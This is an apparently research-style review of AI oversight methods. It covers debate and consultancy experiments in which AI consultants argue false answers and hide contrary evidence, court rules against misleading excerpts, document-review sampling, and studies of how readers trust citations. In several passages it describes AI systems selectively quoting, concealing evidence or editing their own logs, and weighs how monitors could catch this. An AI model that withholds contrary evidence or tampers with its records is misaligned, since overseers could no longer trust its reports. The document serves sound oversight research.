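| Problem | Debates, 2023 | Debates, 2024 | Consultancies, 2023 | Consultancies, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The honest side used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% | 20% | 13% |
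| The judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | – | 52% | 74% |
| The judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% | 20% | 11% |
| The honest debater did not answer its opponent | 21% | 26% | – | – |
| The correct answer was only implicit in the story | 4% | 14% | 8% | 4% |

Most errors in the 2024 debates involved a missed opportunity to quote the story. It often contained a sentence that proved the right answer or refuted a false claim, but the honest debater did not quote it or repeated an earlier quotation instead. More skilled debaters should make fewer of these errors, but skill may not help in the 26% of wrong debate verdicts where the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations at all.

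Dishonest consultants quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. Judges asked for contrary evidence but usually did not get it. They then could not tell an honest consultant with no contrary evidence to show from a dishonest one that was hiding it, a problem economists describe in theories of disclosure. In 14% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge accepted the answer even though the consultant had offered no plausible evidence.

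People who use AI systems are usually in the position of a judge in a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer has no opposing model to consult. An assistant is less likely than an assigned consultant to argue for something false, but when it does, verified quotations alone may not reveal the error.

Model judges also sometimes believed quotations labelled "unverified", although they were instructed not to. A developer could prevent this by deleting unverified quotations before the judge reads the transcript. But the judge would then not see that a debater had invented a quotation, which is a reason to trust that debater less. Honest quotations can also fail a match because of formatting, so it would be better to let the debater correct a failed quotation before it is deleted.

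### Hidden text or a gap in ability

The main objection to these experiments is that the judge is weaker only because the experimenters have hidden the text. A debater that quotes a decisive sentence supplies missing information, and the judge may have needed no help with reasoning. Future AI systems may differ from their overseers in mathematical ability or knowledge, and debate that works for hidden stories may not help with those differences. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made this objection and tested it on nine sets of questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats the objection.

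In three of the nine sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, and a program verified their quotations from it. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge and the debaters saw the same material. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and most of the judges were weaker models.

Debate was better than consultancy throughout. When the article was hidden, debate was also better than letting the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge. When nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over this. Khan and colleagues had found much the same in earlier tests on ten standard question sets with nothing hidden. Debate between copies of GPT-4 beat simpler methods only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

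The objection is a good reason not to assume that debate will help with a difficult proof. It is less damaging to verified quotation, whose main use is to help an overseer who has not read the source. Hiding the article from the judge is realistic for that use. But Kenton and colleagues also found that every judge did best when it could read the article, so an overseer with enough time should still read the source.

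Kenton and colleagues also let consultants choose which answer to defend. On the questions with hidden articles, the consultants chose correctly 88% of the time. Judges were then more accurate overall with a consultant than in a similar debate, where one side chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. This agrees with the rough estimate from the human experiment that judges are more accurate with consultancy when the consultant is wrong less than one time in seven. But when the consultant was wrong, judges were much less likely to notice than in a debate. An opponent is therefore most useful where an occasional undetected error would do serious harm.

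### Code, logic and mathematics

More recent models have had some success when no text is hidden from the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked a strong model to solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Another copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the critic's response, and decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version there was no critic, and the first model defended its own solution.

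A follow-up, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics as a subject. The team scored judges by macro-*F*1, the average of their *F*1 scores for recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones. The table shows five of the eight combinations of models and subject.

| Subject | Stronger model and judge | Solution only | Solution and its defence | Solution and one criticism | Full debate |
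|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |

Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations and made no clear difference in the other three. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted, and a single criticism worked about as well as a full debate. In mathematics, judges did worse when they saw a one-sided defence than when they saw the solution alone. For gpt-oss, debate only undid that harm.

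A good criticism in these tests resembles a decisive quotation. For a program, it might be an input that produces the wrong output, which the judge can check without having to find the error alone. But judges did not always check. Elasky and colleagues found that when the gpt-oss judge reached the right verdict on code, it had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic and 16% to 31% of the time with one.

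Judges who defer to a critic also repeat its mistakes. The Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which may explain part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues concluded that judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time.

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study with human debaters, objected in a comment that this was not really debate, because the critic was free to agree with the solution. Michael also suspected that macro-*F*1 favoured debate over consultancy. Elasky and colleagues replied with ordinary accuracy figures, which still showed gains, such as 7.6 percentage points for the larger Qwen models on code. The first objection still holds, because although a critic that may agree is a useful second opinion, the results do not show what happens when one side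 has to defend a falsehood.

Human judges may also benefit more from debate than weaker models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports this difference from an experiment that kept the debater the same and varied the judge. Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues used only model judges, so their tests may underestimate how much debate would help a person.

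### When a few fact checks made judges worse

A small experiment in 2026 found that letting a judge check a few facts can help the dishonest side. The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the descriptions, debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates.

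The judge could not read the descriptions, but it could check a few factual statements from the debate with an oracle, which was another copy of the model with access to the text. The oracle replied "yes" if the text supported the statement, "no" if the text contradicted it and "not addressed" otherwise. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | Judge with 70 billion parameters | Judge with 8 billion parameters |
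|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

For the larger judge, the rise from 1.9% to 9.4% means the dishonest side won about 30 debates instead of 6. The result for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates.

The experimenter read the debates that judges had decided correctly without checks but incorrectly with them, and found two main causes. In the first, which occurred in about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge checked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater and the oracle rejected it. For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty of iron "without dispute". The text described the payment but did not mention whether there was a dispute. The oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", and the judge lost confidence in the honest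 side.

In about 80% of its cases, the smaller judge made a different mistake. It checked a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant. When the oracle confirmed the statement, the judge wrongly concluded that the dishonest debater had the better argument.

The larger judge was right 98% of the time with no checks, so the dishonest arguments must have been easy to recognise from the transcript alone. The checks could raise its accuracy by at most two percentage points, but could lower it by much more if they distracted the judge. They might help more against a more convincing dishonest debater.

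The experiment also tested an oracle rather than quotations. A quotation could have prevented the error about the penalty, because the judge would have seen that the passage described a payment and did not mention a dispute. But it would not prevent the smaller judge's mistake, because a debater can quote a true but irrelevant sentence, the program will label it "verified", and a careless judge may take the label as support for the whole argument.

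## How courts handle selective documents and excerpts

Judges in real lawsuits, like those in the debate experiments, mostly see what two interested sides choose to show them. Each side can expose the other's omissions, but American courts also have rules about which documents a party must keep and hand over, how lawyers must cite them, and what an opponent can do about a misleading excerpt.

An invented lawsuit shows how these rules fit together. A drug company told doctors that its drug prevents relapse, and patients over 40 are suing it in federal court. The company has 90,000 documents that might matter, including the two-sentence clinical trial report. It wants to quote only the second sentence, about patients under 40. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (the Civil Rules) govern how the case proceeds, and the Federal Rules of Evidence (the Evidence Rules) govern what counts as proof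 at trial. The University of Iowa's *Rules and Laws for Civil Actions* (2025) reprints both sets. State courts have their own versions.

### Preserving the originals

Under Civil Rule 37(e), a court can act against a party that loses electronic information it should have kept for a current or expected lawsuit. Companies therefore tell employees to stop deleting relevant emails as soon as a lawsuit looks likely.

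Suppose the company loses a year of emails about the trial anyway. The court first asks whether the company took reasonable steps to keep them and whether anyone can restore or replace them, perhaps from the recipients' mailboxes. If the company was careless and the emails can't be recovered, the court can order only what is needed to repair any harm to the patients' case. It can presume that the emails were unfavourable to the company, or rule against the company outright, only if the company meant to deprive the patients of them.

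This "intent to deprive" test has applied since December 2015. Allman (2020) describes it as stricter than the "culpable state of mind" test from *Residential Funding*, a 2002 appeals court decision under which carelessness could be enough.

The stricter test fits the economic theory of disclosure, in which missing evidence is a bad sign only if someone may have chosen to withhold it. A failed hard drive destroys helpful and harmful emails alike, so the loss reveals nothing about what they contained. Likewise, an overseer can infer little about an AI agent from a log gap caused by a power cut, but should worry about a gap that begins just after the agent gained permission to edit the log.

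### Handing documents over

The patients' lawyers can ask for documents under Civil Rule 34. They must describe what they want "with reasonable particularity", for example all reports and emails about whether the drug reduces relapse. The company normally has 30 days to respond. It must produce the documents as it ordinarily keeps them or sort them by the categories in the request. The patients therefore normally receive the whole trial report, not an excerpt the company chose.

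If the company objects to part of the request, it must state whether it is withholding anything because of that objection. If it withholds a document as privileged, such as a letter to its lawyers, it must say so and describe the document well enough for the patients to assess the claim. Economists have noted that silence is hard to interpret when the other side may have nothing to show, and these requirements address that problem. The patients learn that a withheld letter exists, though not its contents, and can ask the judge to rule on the privilege claim.

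An overseer could adopt this requirement. An AI system that quotes three passages from a contract would also have to state whether it found any that count against its conclusion. That statement may be false, but it is a specific claim that someone can later check, whereas a silent omission can pass as an accident.

Lawyers almost always put a unique number, called a Bates number, on every page they produce. If the trial report is on page DRUG-004512, anyone in the case can find it in seconds and see what surrounds a quoted sentence. Bates numbers serve the same purpose as numbered sentences for a model that cites by pointing. But lawyers usually add the numbers after choosing what to produce, so the company may have left documents out even if the sequence is unbroken.

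### The lawyer's signature

Under Civil Rule 26(g), a lawyer must sign the company's responses to requests. By signing, the lawyer certifies only that a response follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable. The lawyer therefore doesn't personally guarantee to the patients that the company has found every relevant email. For the disclosures that each side must make without being asked, the lawyer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the disclosure is "complete and correct".

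Other rules also discourage incomplete responses. Under Rule 26(e), a party that learns its response was incomplete in an important way must correct it, unless the other side has already found out. Under Rule 37, a court treats an evasive or incomplete response as a failure to respond. If the patients ask the judge for an order and win, the company or its lawyers will usually have to pay the cost of the request. A company that disobeys the order can lose the case. If a company fails to disclose required information, it usually can't use that information later to help itself, and the judge may tell the jury about the failure.

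A signature gives one person a reason to check, but doesn't ensure they do. The lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* signed a brief without verifying its citations.

### Citing particular passages

Many lawsuits end before trial through summary judgment, in which the judge decides all or part of the case because the two sides have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. Under Civil Rule 56(c), a party that says a fact is beyond dispute must usually support this by "citing to particular parts of materials in the record", so citing a 300-page file as a whole is not enough.

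The company might assert that its drug reduces relapse and cite the second sentence of page DRUG-004512. The patients can answer by citing the first sentence, or by arguing that the second doesn't establish the claim. If they do neither, the judge may treat the claim as undisputed. The judge "need consider only the cited materials", although the rule also allows the judge to consider others.

Precise citation makes checking quick, but it also means the judge reads less of the source. The procedure relies on the patients' lawyers to have the report, understand it and point out the first sentence. An overseer who reads only the passages that an AI system cites is in the same position as the judge, but may have no opposing party to point out what was left out.

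### The rule of completeness

If the case reaches trial, the company's lawyer may read the second sentence to the jury. Evidence Rule 106, known as the rule of completeness, would then apply. Once one side has presented all or part of a statement, the other side can insist on adding the rest, or a separate statement, if the jury "in fairness" ought to consider them together (Counsel Stack, *Federal Rules of Evidence*).

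The patients' lawyer doesn't have to wait for the company to finish its case. The Legal Intelligencer's *Use Rule 106 to Your Advantage* explains that a lawyer can interrupt as soon as the other side introduces the misleading part, during any examination. The jury then doesn't spend days getting used to the figures for younger patients before hearing that the drug did not reduce relapse overall.

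The rule also covers statements in other documents. If the company quoted a 2021 guideline that a 2025 edition had replaced, the patients could ask to introduce the newer edition. They have to persuade the judge that fairness requires any addition.

A dispute over a letter shows what can happen when a judge refuses. In 1982 a Navy training plane crashed in Alabama, killing the instructor, Barbara Rainey, and her student. Their spouses sued the manufacturer, Beech Aircraft, arguing that the engine had lost power, while Beech blamed the pilots.

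John Rainey, the instructor's husband and also a Navy flight instructor, wrote to the Navy's investigator about six months after the crash. His letter argued at length that a power failure was the cause. It also mentioned that Barbara Rainey had tried to cancel the flight, partly because the student was tired, and that either she or the student had turned the plane sharply away when another aircraft came into view unexpectedly. At trial, Beech's lawyer called John Rainey as a witness and asked him only about these two points. When Rainey's own lawyer tried to bring out what the letter said about a power failure, the judge did not allow it, and the jury found for Beech.

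The appeals court relied on Rule 106 and held that this error required a new trial. In *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988), the Supreme Court agreed that the trial judge was wrong, but used the general rules on relevance instead. It reasoned that if one part of a document creates a distorted impression that only another part can correct, the other part is relevant and therefore normally admissible.

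Both points that Beech brought out were in the letter. They would have passed a string match, and a reader with only those passages would have had no reason to suspect that the letter as a whole supported Rainey. Rainey's lawyer could object because Rainey had written the letter. Even so, the correction came more than six years after the crash, which shows how much a right to complete the record depends on the judge who applies it.

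### The 2023 amendment

Until 2023, Rule 106 had a gap that could leave a misleading excerpt uncorrected. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that its contents are true. An important exception lets a party use its opponent's statements against that opponent, but the opponent usually can't introduce them in its own favour.

The committee that drafted the amendment gave the example of a murder suspect who admits he owned the weapon but adds in the same statement that he sold it months before the murder. A prosecutor could introduce the admission and then object to the rest as hearsay. The jury would hear only that the suspect owned the weapon, and would naturally assume he owned it at the time of the murder.

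Courts disagreed about whether an opponent could complete a statement over a hearsay objection, as John Marshall Law School (2023) notes. Some held that a party who uses part of a statement to mislead gives up the right to object to the part that corrects it, according to a committee report that the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025) reproduces. The amendment, in force since December 1, 2023, settled the question in federal courts by allowing the opponent to do so.

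The amendment also extended the rule to unrecorded spoken statements. The committee first proposed to cover "written or oral" statements but dropped those words because a person can also make a statement in American Sign Language or by a gesture, according to minutes from U.S. Courts. Some states still have narrower rules. Pennsylvania's rule covers only written or recorded statements and does not mention hearsay objections, according to Pennsylvania Courts' *Remainder of or Related Writings or Recorded Statements* (2025).

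A hearsay objection serves a reasonable purpose, but it could once block a correction while the misleading excerpt stayed in evidence. An exact-match rule in a quotation check could cause the same problem. If an opponent's correction fails the match because of a scanning error and the software deletes it, the overseer will see only the misleading quotation.

### Adding to a deposition

Much of the evidence in a lawsuit comes from depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial and an officer records the answers. A witness who has asked to review the transcript can change an answer, but must sign a list of the changes and the reasons for them.

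Suppose the company's chief scientist gave these answers in a deposition:

| Page and line | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 84:3 | Did relapse fall? | Yes, by 12 percentage points. |
| 84:9 | In all patients? | No, only in those under 40. |

If the company offers only the first answer, Civil Rule 32(a)(6) lets the patients require it to introduce other parts of the deposition that in fairness should be considered with that answer, such as the second answer. The patients can also introduce other parts themselves. The rule states no fairness requirement for this, although the usual objections to evidence still apply.

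Lawyers normally settle which excerpts to use before the trial. Each side lists the pages and lines it plans to use, the other side replies with "counter-designations", and the judge rules on any objections. Software could easily run the same exchange for an AI overseer. One system submits its passages by number, a second system with the whole source adds others, and the overseer reads both sets in their original order. It is harder to give the second system a reason to look for what the first left out. In the debate experiments, an opponent helped judges most when the judges could not read the source.

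### Originals and summaries

Courts generally prefer a document to somebody's account of it. Under Evidence Rule 1002, a party that wants to prove what a document says must normally produce the original, so the chief scientist can't just tell the jury what the trial report concluded. For electronic files, any printout that accurately reflects the information counts as an original. A copy is usually just as good, unless someone raises a genuine question about whether the original is authentic or the circumstances make the copy unfair to use.

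The rule has exceptions. For example, if the original is lost, a party can prove its contents in other ways, unless that party lost or destroyed it in bad faith. The rule also applies only to proving what a document says, so a nurse who saw patients relapse can testify to that even if a report describes the same events.

The reason for Rule 1002 is similar to the reason for preferring a quotation to a paraphrase, but the rule requires more than a quotation. A party has to produce the document itself, so the other side can read the rest of the page.

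Evidence Rule 1006 allows a summary, chart or calculation in place of records too voluminous to examine conveniently in court, such as 50,000 patient records. The party offering the summary must let the other side examine or copy the records at a reasonable time and place. The judge can also order that party to bring them to court.

An amendment that took effect on December 1, 2024 clarified that a court can admit such a summary as evidence in its own right, whether or not anyone has introduced the underlying records. According to the committee note in *Federal Rules of Evidence*, some courts had mistakenly told juries that these summaries were "not evidence". A chart that only helps explain other evidence falls under the new Rule 107, and the jury normally can't take it into its deliberations.

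Rule 1006 is a useful precedent for answers that no single quotation can support. If an AI system reports that 19 of 20 trials found no benefit, an overseer needs a list of the 20 trials and the relevant passage from each to check the claim. Rule 1006 gives the other side a chance to check the records behind a summary but doesn't require it to do so.

### Testing for missed documents

All these rules depend on the company having found its relevant documents. Lawyers in large cases rarely read everything, and often use technology-assisted review, in which they mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant and software learns from these examples to rank or classify the rest. The lawyers then read the documents that the software rates most likely to be relevant and set the others aside unread.

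Suppose the drug company's software discards 80,000 of the 90,000 documents. Lawyers read the remaining 10,000 and produce 7,200 that are relevant. To estimate how many relevant documents they missed, they read a random sample of 1,500 discarded documents and find 15 that are relevant.

The share of relevant documents in the discarded set is known as the elusion rate:

*e* = 15 / 1,500 = 1%.

If the sample is typical, the 80,000 discarded documents include about 800 relevant ones. Recall, the share of all the relevant documents that the company found, is then

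7,200 / (7,200 + 800) = 90%.

Chance affects which documents end up in the sample. A common approximation puts the 95% margin of error at

1.96 × √(*e*(1 − *e*) / *n*),

where *n* is the sample size. Here the margin is about 0.5 percentage points, so the elusion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%. The company would have missed between 400 and 1,200 relevant documents, and recall would be between 86% and 95%. An exact calculation, which is better when a sample contains so few relevant documents, gives a range of about 85% to 94%. Halving the margin would require a sample of about 6,000.

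A discarded set can contain relevant documents even if a sample of it has none. If a sample of 1,500 documents has none, the true rate in the full set could still be about 0.2%, or 160 missed documents.

A 2018 order in an antitrust case about the price of chicken, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, set out a more careful test. An expert reviewed about 3,000 documents, including 2,000 that the software had excluded, without knowing how the software or earlier reviewers had classified them. Under the order, recall of around 70% to 80% was consistent with an adequate review but did not prove it, and the quantity and nature of the missed documents also mattered.

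### Weaknesses of the test

A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the relevant documents. Suppose the company had produced only 200 relevant documents, and the sample had again found 15 in 1,500. The elusion rate would still be 1%, but recall would be 20%. The table shows how this and two other changes would affect the result.

| Situation | Relevant documents missed | Recall |
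|---|---|---|
| Original example | 800 | 90% |
| The company produced 200 relevant documents instead of 7,200 | 800 | 20% |
| The reviewer overlooked 5 relevant documents in the sample | 1,067 | 87% |
| A keyword search had earlier removed 200,000 other documents, 0.5% of them relevant | 1,800 | 80% |

The last row shows that the test covers only the documents from which the lawyers draw the sample, so it can't detect emails that an employee deleted or a laptop that nobody searched. The recall figure also depends on the 7,200 produced documents being relevant, and careful reviewers often disagree about that.

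Recall also counts every document equally. The company could find 90% of the relevant documents and still miss the one email in which an executive admits that the drug doesn't work. If that email is among the 80,000, a sample of 1,500 has less than a 2% chance of including it.

The test can still help an AI overseer with a large source record. Suppose an agent picks out 40 relevant entries from a log of 10,000, and the overseer reads a random 500 of the others and finds one more relevant entry. The best estimate is that the agent missed about 20, for a recall of 67%. But with only one hit, the true recall could be below 30% or close to 100%. The overseer would need a much larger sample, or a second search by another system, to narrow that range.

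### Generative AI in document review

Some law firms now use generative AI to classify documents. In aiR for Review, a tool from the review software company Relativity, lawyers describe in ordinary language what makes a document relevant, and a language model rates each document, explains the rating and quotes supporting passages. The software checks these quotations against the document with a string match and flags any it can't find. A flag can warn a lawyer about a passage the model invented when it marked a document as relevant. It doesn't help with documents the model wrongly discarded, because nobody may ever open them.

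The main rulings on review technology came before generative AI tools. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Judge Andrew Peck approved the use of technology-assisted review. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), he wrote that courts would clearly permit it when the party producing the documents wanted to use it. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), he refused to force the city to use it, reasoning that the producing party is usually best placed to choose its method. Rulings on generative AI have mostly concerned invented material in court filings, and courts have much less experience with its use in review.

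The Civil Rules on producing documents and signing responses do not name any review method, so a lawyer who uses a language model has the same duty of reasonable inquiry as one who reads every page. The elusion test also works the same way, because it depends only on which documents the lawyers discarded, not on how the software chose them. But if the lawyers rewrite their instructions to the model after seeing the sample, they need a fresh sample. Otherwise they may have corrected only the 15 errors they found and left the other 785.

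### What carries over to AI oversight

The safeguards that software can carry out on its own are the easiest to transfer. An overseer doesn't need the cooperation of the system under oversight to store the originals, number every passage, require precise citations and sample uncited passages at random. Other safeguards need conditions that the overseer may have to create.

| Safeguard in court | Equivalent for an AI system | What may be missing |
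|---|---|---|
| A party must say whether it is withholding documents | The system must say whether it found contrary passages | A way to discover that the statement is false |
| An opponent can complete an excerpt | A second system adds passages | Access to the whole source and a reason to search it |
| A lawyer certifies a response | A named person signs off on the system's answer | Time to check and a penalty for failing to |
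| The other side can inspect the records behind a summary | The system lists the passages behind each figure | Someone who will inspect them |
| An expert reviews a sample of discarded documents | A person or another model reviews a sample of unquoted passages | A reviewer who does not share the system's blind spots |

The overseer of an AI system has a large advantage over the patients in the lawsuit, who need rules on production because the company holds the documents. A hospital that asks a model about its own guidelines already has the full text and can give it to a second model for far less than a second legal team would cost. The overseer loses this advantage when the system controls the evidence, as when an agent searches the web alone or keeps its own log, and preserving that evidence then matters as much as it does in court.

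Access to the full document does not guarantee that anyone will object to a selective excerpt. The patients want to win and will lose money if they overlook the first sentence of the report. A second model has no such incentive unless its developer has trained or instructed it to look for omissions.

Penalties are harder to transfer. Suppose that hiding a passage gains a party *g*, that someone discovers it with probability *d*, and that the penalty is *F*. A party that cares only about the expected result will hide the passage if

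*g* > *dF*.

If an overseer audits 5% of a system's answers and always catches an omission in those it audits, the penalty for an omission has to be at least 20 times the gain to deter it. Unlike a lawyer, a model can't lose money, a case or a licence to practise, although the company that built or deployed it might. A penalty can deter the model itself only if it changes how the model behaves in future.

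Lawyers also owe the court a duty of candour, but in an ordinary lawsuit they don't have to volunteer every damaging fact, because the system relies on the other side to bring those out. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct are stricter when the other side is absent, as when a party asks for an emergency order before its opponent can be heard. Under Model Rule 3.3(d), the lawyer must then tell the judge all the material facts they know that would help the judge reach an informed decision, including those that hurt the client.

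People who use an AI assistant also usually hear only one side. By the same standard, an assistant that quotes the trial report's second sentence would have to quote the first as well, without being asked.

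## How readers use quotations and citations

How much a quotation helps depends on whether people read it and can judge the answer from it. In court, lawyers have a reason to read what the other side cites. People who ask an AI assistant a question have to do that reading themselves, and they often skip it.

### When an explanation helps

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI system's answer. The paper tries to explain the results of many experiments in which people received a system's recommendation and an explanation of it, such as a list of the factors that had influenced it most. Researchers hoped for "complementary performance", meaning that the person and the system together would do better than either alone. This usually did not happen, and explanations sometimes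 made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from this research:

| Did the explanation let people verify the answer? | Did person and system together beat both alone? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but they also did so without the explanation | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

Fok and Weld already knew how the experiments had turned out when they classified the explanations, so the perfect match is weaker evidence than it looks.

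One of the five successes involved mazes. Finding a way out can take a long time, but if the system draws a route, a person can quickly trace it and see whether it works. Suppose that a person can always tell whether the system's answer is right, and works out the answer alone when it is wrong. If the system is right with probability *a* and the person with probability *h*, together they are right with probability

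*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*.

A person who is right 80% of the time would reach 82% even with a system that is right 10% of the time.

A quotation can be enough to verify an answer. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a sentence from a trusted source that says Ulm settles it, and the rest of the source can't change that. A quotation isn't enough when the rest of the text can change the answer. If the question is whether a film review is positive, a system could accurately quote the reviewer's praise for the special effects even though the review goes on to call the film terrible. Whether a drug works in general is more like the question about the review.

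Some explanations can verify only one of the possible answers. A route through a maze proves that there is a way out, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Fok and Weld also predict that people deciding which of a maze's three exits is nearest will need to see the shortest route to each, not just to the one the system recommends. They did not test this, but if they are right, an overseer choosing between two readings of a document needs the best passages for both.

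### Trust in citations that nobody has read

Citations can make an answer seem more trustworthy even when they have nothing to do with it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten of their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. Some participants saw irrelevant addresses, taken from other people's questions.

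Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In an analysis that adjusted for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. Ding and colleagues write that the increase held even for random citations, but they do not report a test of the 0.13-point increase. They also treat about 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

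Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, provide stronger evidence from a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read Google's AI-generated answers to questions such as how often adults need vaccines. Reference links increased their trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The effect was the same whether the links were valid, broken or invented.

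A third experiment found a weaker effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, sometimes with source icons below it. The icons did not significantly raise trust. Participants also struggled to recognise errors, rating the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and incorrect ones at 3.63. The incorrect answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high.

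None of these experiments showed people a quoted passage, so they didn't test whether an irrelevant quotation would be as persuasive as an irrelevant link. Readers might notice sooner that a quotation is irrelevant because they can see its words on the screen. But a "verified" label could make the claim beside it seem more credible than it should, and some model judges in the debate experiments accepted quotations even when they were labeled "unverified".

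### How often people open sources

Most people sometimes check AI answers, but they seem to check only a small share. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 95% said they verified answers some but not all of the time, and only 14 people said they always did. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants hovered over a citation, which showed only a web address, for 193 (10%) of the 1,976 answers that had citations.

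*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also measured whether sources improved people's answers. The researchers gave 308 American adults eight difficult yes/no or either/or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI system called Theta answered each one and was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, with links to three real and relevant web pages, or with both. The table shows how often participants then answered correctly.

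| What Theta provided | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, most of all when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation. Sources also made people more confident. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

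The best choice depends on how accurate the system is. Let *a* be the share of questions that it gets right. Sources alone lead to more correct answers than sources with an explanation if

73.4*a* + 31.8(1 − *a*) > 79.9*a* + 23.1(1 − *a*),

which holds when *a* is below about 57%. Most current systems are probably more accurate than that on factual questions, so a developer who looked only at total accuracy would include the explanation. People would then catch fewer of the system's errors, which is what an overseer is there to do. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate system in the same way.

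Participants opened a source in 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never did. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Across all questions, those who opened a source took 2.1 minutes per question, and the others took 1.1. People chose whether to click, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from more careful people clicking more.

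People who opened a source still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time when Theta was wrong. The links led to whole web pages, and some readers may not have found the sentence they needed.

### Whether exact passages make checking faster

A quotation saves the reader from searching the page. The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed tended to prefer excerpts to bare links for this reason, and one admitted not checking links when in a rush. Research systems more often use in-line citations, which appear in 62% of the studies surveyed in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025). ChatGPT and NotebookLM use them too, according to *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026).

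Worledge and colleagues made the most direct comparison between quotation and paraphrase. They had GPT-4 answer questions with exact quotations and then rewrite each answer as a paraphrase. Thirty-one paid annotators judged whether the citations supported every claim in a sentence, while software timed them. No annotator saw two versions of the same question. Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer to check than quoted ones. The difference remained when the researchers counted only fully supported sentences, so unsupported claims did not explain it.

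Both versions highlighted the cited passages in the source, so the annotators didn't have to search for them. The extra time therefore came mostly from deciding whether two differently worded sentences meant the same thing. With an ordinary link to a whole document, readers would also have to find the passage, so the advantage of quotation would probably be larger.

Another system in the study wrote its answer first and looked for citations afterwards. Its sentences took three times as long to check as quoted ones, but they also had more citations each (3.1 compared with 1.2), which must account for some of the difference.

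Unsupported sentences were also easier to spot in the quoted answers. About 10% of sentences lacked full support, and two-thirds of those had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. In answers that condensed the quotations, 15% of sentences lacked full support. Two-thirds of those had a relevant citation that supported only part of the sentence, so a reader had to compare the sentence closely with the cited text.

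But annotators found the quoted answers less useful. When a user asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer contained four sentences about the films and their directors but no direct answer. The condensed version began with "No". An overseer might want the conclusion in the system's own words, with the quotations below it.

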